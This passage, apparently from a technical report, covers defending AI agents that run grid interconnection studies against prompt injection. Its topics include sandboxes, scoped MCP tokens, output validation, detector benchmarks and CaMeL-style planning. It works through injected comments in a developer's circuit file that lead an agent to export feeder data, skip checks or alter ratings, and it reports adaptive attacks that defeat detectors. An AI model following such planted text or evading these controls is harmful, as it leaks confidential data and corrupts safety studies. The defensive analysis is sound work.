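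The utility could run the interconnection study in a virtual machine that has no network access and holds copies of the two circuit files and one folder for the report, then delete the machine. A hijacked agent in it could not read other feeders or stored passwords. It could still scale the loads in its copy, move the regulator taps, or put feeder details in a report that the engineer then sends to the developer. But it could not damage the approved feeder model, so the engineer could check the solved circuit against that model.

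## Scoped credentials, authorisation and human approval

A utility may keep feeder models and measurements outside the sandbox, on machines that answer any request with valid credentials. A scoped credential is an access token that works only for named operations and resources, and only for a limited time, so it restricts which of the agent's requests those machines will accept.

### How a client gets a token

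Suppose the utility moves the simulation server in the interconnection study to an internal machine, and the desktop application reaches it over Streamable HTTP. For such servers, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. An authorization server, here the utility's login service, issues the tokens. The exchange goes as follows:

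1. The client sends a request without a token. The simulation server refuses it and returns the address of a document about itself, usually with the scopes (named permissions) that the request needs.
2. The client reads the document, which names the login service, and fetches the login service's own description.
3. The client identifies itself, for example with a web address where its developer publishes its details.
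4. The client generates a random secret and opens the login page in the engineer's browser. The request includes a hash of the secret, the scopes, and the simulation server's address in a field called `resource`.
5. The engineer logs in and approves. The login service sends the browser back to the client with a code and, in most cases, the login service's own name.
6. The client compares that name with the one it recorded earlier. It then sends the code, the original secret and the simulation server's address to the login service, which returns an access token.
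7. The client attaches the token to every later request.

An attacker who intercepts the authorisation code can't exchange it for a token without the secret. The client puts the token in a message header, so the language model never reads it, and an attacker will find it hard to make the model reveal it through hidden text. Hidden text can still make the model choose a harmful call, and the client will attach the token to that call too.

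### What ties the token to one server

The login service uses the `resource` field to record in the token which server the token is for, and the simulation server must reject any token meant for another server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required clients to name the server since June 2025, according to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection works only when the login service supports the field, so a utility with an older login service should test for that support first.

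If the simulation server also needs load measurements from a database, the Model Context Protocol specification requires it to obtain its own token for the database and forbids it from passing on the engineer's. Passing on the engineer's token would be easiest for the developer, but the database would then have to accept tokens issued for a different service. Anyone who found such a token in the simulation server's logs could query the database directly and avoid any limits the simulation server applies. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the database's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong source.

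If the simulation server's own token covers every feeder, the server can become a confused deputy, so it must check what each engineer is allowed to see before it uses that token.

A local server, such as the one in the original study, does not use this exchange. A stdio server is supposed to take any credentials it needs from its environment, and it normally runs with the same rights as the application that started it. MathWorks' MATLAB server and the PowerMCP servers work this way, so a token can limit what they do on remote services but not on the workstation. If a server has a tool that runs code, that code may also be able to read the token from the environment.

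### The July 2026 revision

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several security changes, including the comparison of names in step 6. A client that uses many servers may deal with many login services, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a code from an honest one. Clients must now compare the name whenever the login service sends it, but login services are only advised to send it. Clients must also store credentials separately for each login service and never reuse them with another. The revision deprecates the older method that let clients register automatically with a login service they had just discovered.

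The largest change in the new MCP specification is the removal of sessions, so a server now recognises a circuit open in the simulator only by the handle (an identifier) that the model sends back. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that this moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. A handle is a string in the conversation, so hidden text can supply one or make the model read one, and Kale considers a planted handle a valid credential.

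That is true only of servers that accept a handle as proof of identity, which the Model Context Protocol forbids. A server that uses authorization must verify every request, and it should tie each handle to the user who received it. But Kale is right that the developer has to write this check. RTE's server, for instance, maps session identifiers to power networks in memory, and any shared server that does this must also record who owns each network.

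Tying handles to users does not fully protect against injection. If the engineer has a second feeder open, hidden text could lead the agent to use that feeder's handle. The request would carry the right engineer's token, so the server would accept it. Tying each handle to one study as well would prevent this.

SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarizes further objections that Akamai raised before the final text appeared. The revision requires a tool's name in both the web request's header and the message. A gateway that reads only the header could let through a call whose header names a voltage query but whose message asks for an export. The revision defines an error for such mismatches, but the server has to check for them. Akamai also warns that attackers could start resource-intensive operations and leave them running,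 which would be expensive on a licensed solver.

### What the NSA found in May

The NSA's guidance came out two months before the revision and refers to the November 2025 specification. The table compares the guidance's main findings with the July text.

| NSA finding, May 2026 | Position after the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| Authorization is optional, and many servers have no authentication | Still optional |
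| Servers that do authenticate users often don't separate rights such as reading and changing | Scopes can separate them, but each server has to define and check its own |
| The protocol does not require tokens to expire | Short lifetimes are only a recommendation |
| An attacker who takes over a session can impersonate the client | The protocol no longer has sessions, but unchecked handles carry a similar risk |
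| A trusted server can gain new functions without new approval | No new approval rule |
| MCP does not check the integrity of messages itself | No signatures added |
| Many servers keep poor logs or none | Audit logs are still left to developers |

The revision removes the session problem in its old form and leaves most of the rest to whoever builds or installs the server. SC Media reports that the revision mandates OAuth 2.1, but the published specification keeps authorisation optional and applies the OAuth rules only to implementations that support authorisation.

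A utility can't assume that a server on its own network requires a login. Kale cites a Censys scan from April that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. The NSA recommends regularly scanning the internal network for unauthenticated or unauthorized servers. These scans would also find a community server that an engineer installed for one project and forgot.

### A permission policy for the interconnection study

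The following policy assumes the internal simulation server described above and calls the utility's network "feeder 12".

| Rule | How the utility enforces it |
|---|---|
| Read only the developer's file and feeder 12 | The token names both, and the server compares them with every call |
| Write only to a working copy and one report | The server makes the copy and has no tool that changes the approved feeder model |
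| Send nothing out | The login service issues no export permission, and the desktop application has no mail or web server connected |
| End with the study | The token expires after an hour, and the server deletes the working copy and its handle |

MCP supports scopes but doesn't define any for power networks, so the utility has to define its own, such as "read feeder 12", and program the server to enforce them. When the server first refuses a request, it should also name the scopes required. If it doesn't, the client is supposed to request every scope the server advertises, and the engineer may approve the whole list.

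The one-hour limit is a compromise. If a study takes five minutes, the token stays valid for another 55 unless the login service can revoke it. If a study takes more than an hour, the engineer has to log in again. The login service could issue a refresh token so that the client could get new access tokens without another login, but this would defeat the purpose of the fourth rule.

### One injected request under the policy

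In the earlier example, a comment in the developer's file described a copy of the feeder summary as a required attachment to the application. The agent opens the file and loads feeder 12, both of which the policy allows. It then calls the export tool. The token has no export permission, so the server rejects the call and returns the name of the missing scope.

The client may still get permission to export after the refusal. Under the specification, a client acting for a user should respond to a missing scope by requesting a new token that adds the missing scope to the old ones. A login page would then open in the engineer's browser with a request for permission to export. The request looks legitimate because it comes from the utility's own login service, and the engineer might approve it to get the report they are waiting for. The login service therefore has to refuse the export scope for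 this kind of study, even if the engineer approves the request.

If the agent tries another feeder, the server refuses that too, and the agent has no tool for sending mail. Several harmful actions still pass:

- The agent can put feeder details in the report, which the utility may send to the developer.
- It can scale the loads in the working copy.
- It can add the plant at half its real rating.
- It can leave out part of the voltage check.

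Narrower tools would prevent the second and third of these. The study has to add elements to the feeder but not edit existing ones, so the server can offer a permission that only allows adding. The tool that adds the plant can read the plant's definition directly from the developer's file, so that the language model never enters the rating itself. Neither change affects the report or the missing check, because the agent still has to write the report and decide which results to request.

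### Where defences sit

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks into six layers according to which component should stop them. Each attack has a primary defence, placed at the earliest point with enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary defence that limits the damage if the first fails. The paper then assesses how many of the attacks in each layer could be addressed by 13 existing products. The middle column below applies the layers to the interconnection study.

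| Layer | What it could do in the study | Most attacks covered by one product |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to ignore the developer's comment | 44% |
| Host | Compare a call with the engineer's request, and refuse to connect a mail server | 38% |
| Client | Keep tokens apart and check the login service's name | 36% |
| Server | Restrict calls to feeder 12 and the working copy | 50% |
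| Network | Authenticate both ends and encrypt the messages | 50% |
| Registry and supply chain | Admit only reviewed servers | 100% |

These percentages are judgements about each product's design, made without running the attacks. A product covers an attack if it could reasonably detect, block or constrain it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also list the supply chain among the poorly defended layers, although one product covers all of its attacks in their table and another covers 83%. Their figures better support the conclusion that the host is poorly defended, since no product covers more than 38% of the attacks there.

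The gap at the host matters for simulation because only the host has both the engineer's request and the output of every server. The simulation server can determine that a call concerns feeder 12, but it has no record of what the engineer asked for. None of the 13 products covers control-flow hijacking, a host-layer attack in which an attacker redirects the agent's sequence of steps, for instance to skip validation. An example is the note in Xia's OpenDSS test that described verification as unnecessary.

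Enforcement can also stop legitimate work, as Maloyan and Namiot found when they blocked all transfers between servers. A policy written for one kind of study should block less of it, because the policy can allow the transfer that the study needs and refuse others without asking for approval. Nobody appears to have measured this on a simulator.

### What an engineer can usefully approve

MathWorks asks users of its MATLAB server to review every call and proceed only when "confident the call will do exactly what you expect". The interconnection study has six tool calls, so engineers at a utility with 200 applications a year would have to review 1,200 approval dialogs. If two of the developers' files were hostile and each caused one harmful call, the engineers would have to spot those two calls among the 1,200.

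Users may stop reading approval requests. Both veganmosfet and Invariant Labs describe users who always allow calls, which makes approval fatigue plausible, but neither counts how often users approve a call without reading it. Narrow scopes can add to the burden of approval. Model Context Protocol warns that badly configured scopes may require frequent user interaction, while its security guidance warns that users decline dialogs listing too many permissions.

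The content of an approval dialog probably matters as much as how often it appears. Suppose hidden text leads the agent to scale 40 loads by 0.8. With a code-running tool, the engineer might see an 80-line program in which one line multiplies a list by 0.8, and would have to understand the program well enough to realise that this line does not belong. With a typed tool, the dialog might list 40 plausible load values, and the engineer would have to remember the correct ones to notice the change. A dialog could instead state the effect: "Changes 40 existing loads in feeder 12, each by −20%." An engineer who had only asked for a new plant to be added could reject that immediately.

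An ordinary program has to describe the change to the engineer by comparing the circuit before and after it. If the language model wrote the description, the hidden text that caused the change could also influence what it says. When a tool runs code, nobody can reliably work out in advance what an arbitrary program will do. The server can instead run the code on a copy of the circuit inside a sandbox and ask the engineer to approve the differences before anything else uses the result. The sandbox still has to block network access, because comparing the two circuits will not show whether the code also sent one of them elsewhere.

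The dialog also has to show everything it asks the engineer to approve. Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires clients that install local servers with one click to show the start-up command in full. The same rule for tool calls would have helped in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the stolen text ran off the side of the window.

Picault and Goubet describe a workflow that RTE plans, in which a planning agent proposes the steps of a study and a person approves them before the work starts. The agent asks for approval again when the study enters a new round of actions, and critical actions always need explicit approval. Picault and Goubet connect this to the EU AI Act, which they read as requiring human oversight of AI in power grids.

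Approving a plan has a security advantage that they don't discuss. If the agent writes the plan before it opens the developer's file, nothing in the file can influence the plan. The host could then compare each call with the approved steps and flag an export, since no step includes one. This protection is weaker if the agent revises the plan after reading the file. It also depends on how detailed the plan is. For example, "add the plant and check voltages" does not rule out adding the plant at half its rating. RTE has not yet tested the workflow with users, but it intends to run user studies and focus groups with early adopters.

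A utility could therefore use the policy to allow or refuse most calls automatically. It could allow read-only tools, such as the one in MathWorks' server that checks a script without running it, and refuse exports. The engineer would approve the plan at the start and the list of circuit changes at the end, reducing the decisions from 1,200 a year to 400. Someone still has to read the finished report before it leaves the utility.

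### Audit logs

The NSA recommends keeping logs that let an investigator follow a sequence of actions across sessions, including who made each call and which calls the server refused, and sending them to the organisation's existing security monitoring. For the injected request, the logs would show that the agent opened the developer's file, loaded feeder 12 and then asked for an export that nobody had requested. An investigator would need to read these entries together, because each could have an innocent explanation on its own. Model Context Protocol's guidance also recommends logging every request for additional scopes and what the login service granted, which would record the attempt to use the refusal to gain a new permission.

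These records are spread across the host, the login service and the simulation server. The July revision deprecates MCP's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. It also documents how a request can carry a shared trace identifier, so the utility can match the host's record of a call with the server's. Developers have to implement this.

A log may still not show who decided to make the call. The simulation server receives the engineer's token whether the engineer asked for an export or the developer's comment led the agent to request one. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP that gives agents and tools their own identities and attaches a security context to each operation, covering identity, delegation and risk. The log could then record that an agent made the call on the engineer's behalf. The paper illustrates the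 design with examples and lists which control addresses which threat. Even with this extension, an investigator would need the host's copy of the conversation to find the comment that prompted the call.

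## Validating tool output and separating data from instructions

A sentence in the developer's file can cause an agent to enter a wrong rating or write a misleading report, even if the agent has narrow credentials. A utility can also act earlier by validating tool output, which means checking the form and content of what a tool returns before the model or a person relies on it. The NSA advises treating every tool output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a vetted component.

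### Returning numbers instead of a log

A raw solver log can run to hundreds of lines and may quote any name in the developer's file. A basic voltage check needs very little of it, so the server can return a short record instead:

| Field | Allowed values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Converged | True or false | True |
| Iterations | Whole number from 0 to 100 | 7 |
| Lowest voltage, per unit | 0.000 to 2.000, with three decimals | 0.968 |
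| Index of that bus | Whole number from 1 to 123 | 57 |

An ordinary program rejects the record if a field is missing, has the wrong type or is out of range. The table allows 2 × 101 × 2,001 × 123 different records, or about 50 million, which is fewer than the number of six-letter strings. A record therefore has too little room for a request to export the feeder model. A solar study would also need the highest voltage and its bus, which would add room for only a few more letters. The numbers can still be wrong, so the utility also needs the checks on inputs and results described earlier.

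Grid-Orch's structured results still include bus names, which could carry instructions to the model. Its error hints could do the same if they quoted the solver's messages, but the server could return an error code and the element's index instead. If a host gives the model the circuit file, which Grid-Orch publishes as a resource, the model would also see all the comments that the structured results leave out.

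To keep any instructions hidden in bus names from reaching the model, the server can number the buses when it loads the circuit and show the model only the numbers. An ordinary program then restores the names in the finished report. If the engineer asks about "rg60", a lookup tool can return its number. The model loses some information this way. In Liu and colleagues' example, the agent identified rg60 as the output of a voltage regulator, which it could not have done from "bus 57" alone. To supply that information, the server could add a field for bus type, filled from a fixed list.

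A utility could also keep the names from its own approved feeder model and replace only the developer's. Limiting names to 20 letters and digits is easier still, but a short phrase would still fit. Useful information in comments needs its own fields. For example, the developer could enter the plant's maximum export of 1.8 megawatts as a number on the application form, where a program can check it.

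### Detectors and their false alarms

Manuals, emails and diagram notes can't be reduced to numbers, so a utility can screen them with a detector, usually a small language model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. The detector reads a tool's output before the agent does, and the host withholds anything the detector flags.

Researchers have tested many of these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. AgentDojo measures both how many attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent completes, so it can show whether a defence makes the agent less useful.

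Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested four detectors on AgentDojo, among other defences. They used AgentDojo's fixed attack text first, then an attacker that rewrote its text until it worked. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Detector | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
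| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a detector. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion but stopped almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stricter detectors would keep even their modest resistance if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. One of the detectors that Hu and colleagues tried on poisoned tool descriptions also flagged most of the harmless ones.

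Even with a much better detector, most alarms would be false. Suppose it catches 90% of hostile files and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If two of a utility's 200 files a year are hostile, it will flag about ten harmless files and, on average, 1.8 hostile ones. An engineer could check a dozen files a year. If the detector wrongly flagged 40% of harmless files, it would raise about 80 false alarms a year, and the engineer would probably switch it off.

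Technical text is likely to raise the false alarm rate because much of it legitimately contains instructions. An OpenDSS circuit consists of commands, a solver's warning may include advice to raise the iteration limit, and a manual is mostly instructions. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test for agents that run computer networks, comes from the nearest technical field. It lists logs, tickets and runbooks among the places where an attacker can hide instructions, and a runbook is itself a list of steps to carry out. Detectors can also misclassify unusual strings as attacks. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the Protect AI detector redacted some of the secrets that the attacker was trying to steal because it misclassified them in this way. Serial numbers and hashes in an engineering file might cause similar errors. No published test appears to give a false alarm rate for simulation files.

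Keyword scanning, which the NSA also recommends, works better on the circuit file than on the English text around it. A parser can identify exactly which words in a circuit are commands, so it can accept definitions of inverters and transformers and reject the command that reaches the operating system without guessing what the developer meant.

### Attackers who adapt

The adaptive attack in the table runs in a loop. One language model writes hostile texts, the attacker tries them on the defended agent, another model scores how close each came to success, and the first model revises the best ones. The attacker had up to 800 attempts per scenario, but successful attacks against the four detectors typically took only 21 to 46.

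Testing only with fixed attacks can greatly overstate an agent's security. Without any added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but 75% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Two popular defences change only the prompt. Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 99% of the time when the prompt marked the boundaries between trusted and untrusted text, and 95% of the time when it repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call again. The attacker got past MELON in 89% of scenarios with Gemini and, when given a full description of it, learned to write text that took effect only in the first run.

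Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario.

These attackers could watch the agent work and, for the detectors, read the confidence score. A solar developer would have a harder time, because they might learn only whether the utility had approved or rejected the plant, unless they could get a copy of the utility's detector to test attacks on. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

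Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, repeated the exercise with current models and a stronger attacker. Sixteen agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and a leaderboard, and made up to a combined 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target model resisted every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker.

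| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are open-weight models that a utility could run on its own machines, but a patient attacker would probably get past any of them. The strength of the attacker also matters. Against the weaker Gemini Flash attackers, Argon had resisted the first 150 attempts in 99% to 100% of scenarios. A model that looks safe today may therefore become less safe as better attacking models appear, even if it stays the same.

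These figures describe the models alone, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's outside defences. The attacker's goals were harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, so a model couldn't resist the attack by recognising that an action was dangerous. In this respect the test is closer to simulation work than AgentDojo is, because entering half a plant's rating doesn't look dangerous either. In a smaller trial with the outside defences on and AgentDojo's openly malicious goals, a weaker version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The defences, goals, attacker and number of attempts all differed between the two tests, so we can't tell how much the defences helped.

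AgentDojo's fixed attacks now largely fail against leading models, and researchers have extended the test in several ways. Some keep its tasks and add adaptive attackers. AgentDyn replaces AgentDojo's short, predictable tasks with open-ended ones. MultiAgentDojo, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, divides AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents. They found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of their attack cases without any defence, but they warn that this may be due more to weak attacks than to the model's robustness.

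### A planner that never reads the file

Some model will be deceived, so the third defence is to design the system to limit the harm. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into two language models. A planner decides which tools to call, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text so that the planner never sees it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this split and also tracks where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. In the interconnection study, they would work as follows:

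1. The planner reads the engineer's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole study as a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the developer's file, extract the plant's rating and bus, load feeder 12, add the plant, solve, compare each voltage with 0.95 and 1.05, and write the report.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the contents of the developer's file in a variable that the planner never sees.
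3. The quarantined model reads the contents and fills in a fixed form with a number for the rating and an index for the bus.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The rating comes from the developer's file. The voltages depend on both the file and the feeder model, so they carry the labels of both.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the call and the labels and allows or denies it. The utility's policy could let the report go to the engineer's folder and refuse to put it anywhere the developer can read.

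The comment that describes a copy of the feeder summary as a required attachment now has little effect. The quarantined model reads the comment but can't export anything, and the planner had already written the program, with no export step, before anyone opened the file.

The comment can still corrupt a value. If it leads the quarantined model to enter 1 megawatt instead of 2, the label will correctly list the developer's file as the source, and the value will not violate the policy. A parser can read the rating directly from a circuit file, so the quarantined model is needed only for documents in ordinary language.

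Untrusted data can also determine which of the planner's prewritten steps run. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Suppose the program contains the rule "if the solution fails, reduce the loads by 10% and try again". A developer who submits a plant that makes the first solution fail would get the smaller loads without injecting any instruction. Somebody therefore has to review the branches as well as the main steps.

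CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions, because the planner needs them to write the program. If a unit converter's description told the model to halve a plant's rating, that instruction would reach the planner directly. A utility that uses CaMeL therefore still has to pin and review its tool servers.

The labels can block leaks that a sandbox would allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing mail. An injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from. However, the labels can be too restrictive. Even the single word "pass" becomes confidential because it depends on the feeder model, so the engineer would have to release it before the developer could learn the result.

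### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo with five models and no policies, so their results measure only the protection of the planner. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% with it. The remaining successes all occurred because one agent put text from a tool's result into its request to another agent, whose planner then read the text as an instruction from its user. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, no attack succeeded. RTE's multi-agent design for grid studies would also need protection against this kind of attack.

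They used fixed attack text, so the zero result is weaker evidence than it looks. CaMeL's structure is a better argument for it. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their adaptive tests because, in most of their scenarios, the planner finishes before any hostile text arrives, so the attack would have been certain to fail. This argument depends on the interpreter having no security flaws. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds a similar agent on a formally verified interpreter, reports finding some in CaMeL. It also reports classes of tasks for which the defences had to be relaxed.

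On AssetOpsBench, a test of agents for managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate data channel lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two models. If the 13.4-point drop carried over to interconnection studies, a utility with 200 applications a year would have to finish about 27 more of them by hand. AssetOpsBench doesn't involve running a simulator, so the real number could be quite different.

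Part of the drawback comes from writing the program in advance, because the planner has to say how to use each result before it knows what the result looks like. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's output to both of their tests. Structured records, which also help against injection, make planning easier because their format is known beforehand. A planner can write "if converged is false" for such a record, but it can't write useful instructions for a log whose layout it has never seen.

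*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a finding by AgentDyn's developers that CaMeL completed none of that benchmark's tasks, which are less predictable. The paper presents GAAP, which also tracks where data goes but lets the agent plan in several rounds. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent and did slightly worse on AgentDyn in some cases. These results come from GAAP's own developers, but they suggest that much of CaMeL's drop in task completion comes from planning everything at once rather than from tracking the data.

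Another improvement checks the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a diagram of its possible steps and have a model checker, a tool for formal proofs, test every path through it. A utility could require that

A[¬write_report U list_voltages]

which means that on every path, the agent writes no report until it has listed the voltages. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planner can repair the program before it has used a solver licence. This guards against a missing voltage check, though not against false voltages. The method also simplifies loops, so it can reject some programs that are in fact safe.

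### When a simulation fails

If the simulation of the feeder with the new plant does not converge, an ordinary agent would read the log, find that a transformer has the wrong connection or that a control keeps switching back and forth, change one thing and try again. CaMeL's planner can't read the log, because the log contains names from the developer's file. It would have to write a branch for every likely cause in advance.

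In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the programs for agents that operate a computer screen averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. About 40% of the branch conditions depended on something the agent observed during the task. Hostile content can steer the agent at each of those branches, and diagnosing a solver would probably need many branches of the same kind.

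A fixed workflow can often find the cause of a convergence failure without reading the log. It could solve the feeder alone, then with the plant connected but producing nothing, then at half output and at full output. If the feeder fails on its own, the fault is in the utility's model. If the trouble starts when the idle plant is connected, the connection or the transformer is the likely cause. If the solution fails only at full output, the plant may be too large for the line or its controls may be unstable. The workflow bases every decision on whether a solution converged and uses no text from the file.

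Grid-Orch's skills already work this way. The capacitor-placement skill tries many positions, and each new trial depends on the voltages from earlier ones. On the 123-bus feeder, it removed all the voltage violations in 7.5 seconds with a cloud model. Liu and colleagues report that a skill makes from five to more than 50 tool calls, so it can adapt a good deal to its results without a language model reading them. But somebody has to write each skill, and it covers only the faults its author thought of.

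For the other faults, the utility can give the log to a separate session that has no export, mail or editing tools. The model in that session chooses a cause from a list of perhaps ten and gives the index of the element concerned. The main agent receives only those two values. Hidden text in the log could still produce a wrong diagnosis, so no diagnosis should trigger a step that would be harmful if it were wrong. If the session returned a written summary instead, the developer's words could reach the main agent.

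When no cause on the list fits, the engineer can read the log, which is slower but necessary only in unusual cases. Exploratory work is harder to arrange because almost every step is unusual. An engineer who wants an agent to read everything and decide freely could give it a public test feeder and no way to send data out, then repeat the useful steps on the confidential feeder with a fixed plan.
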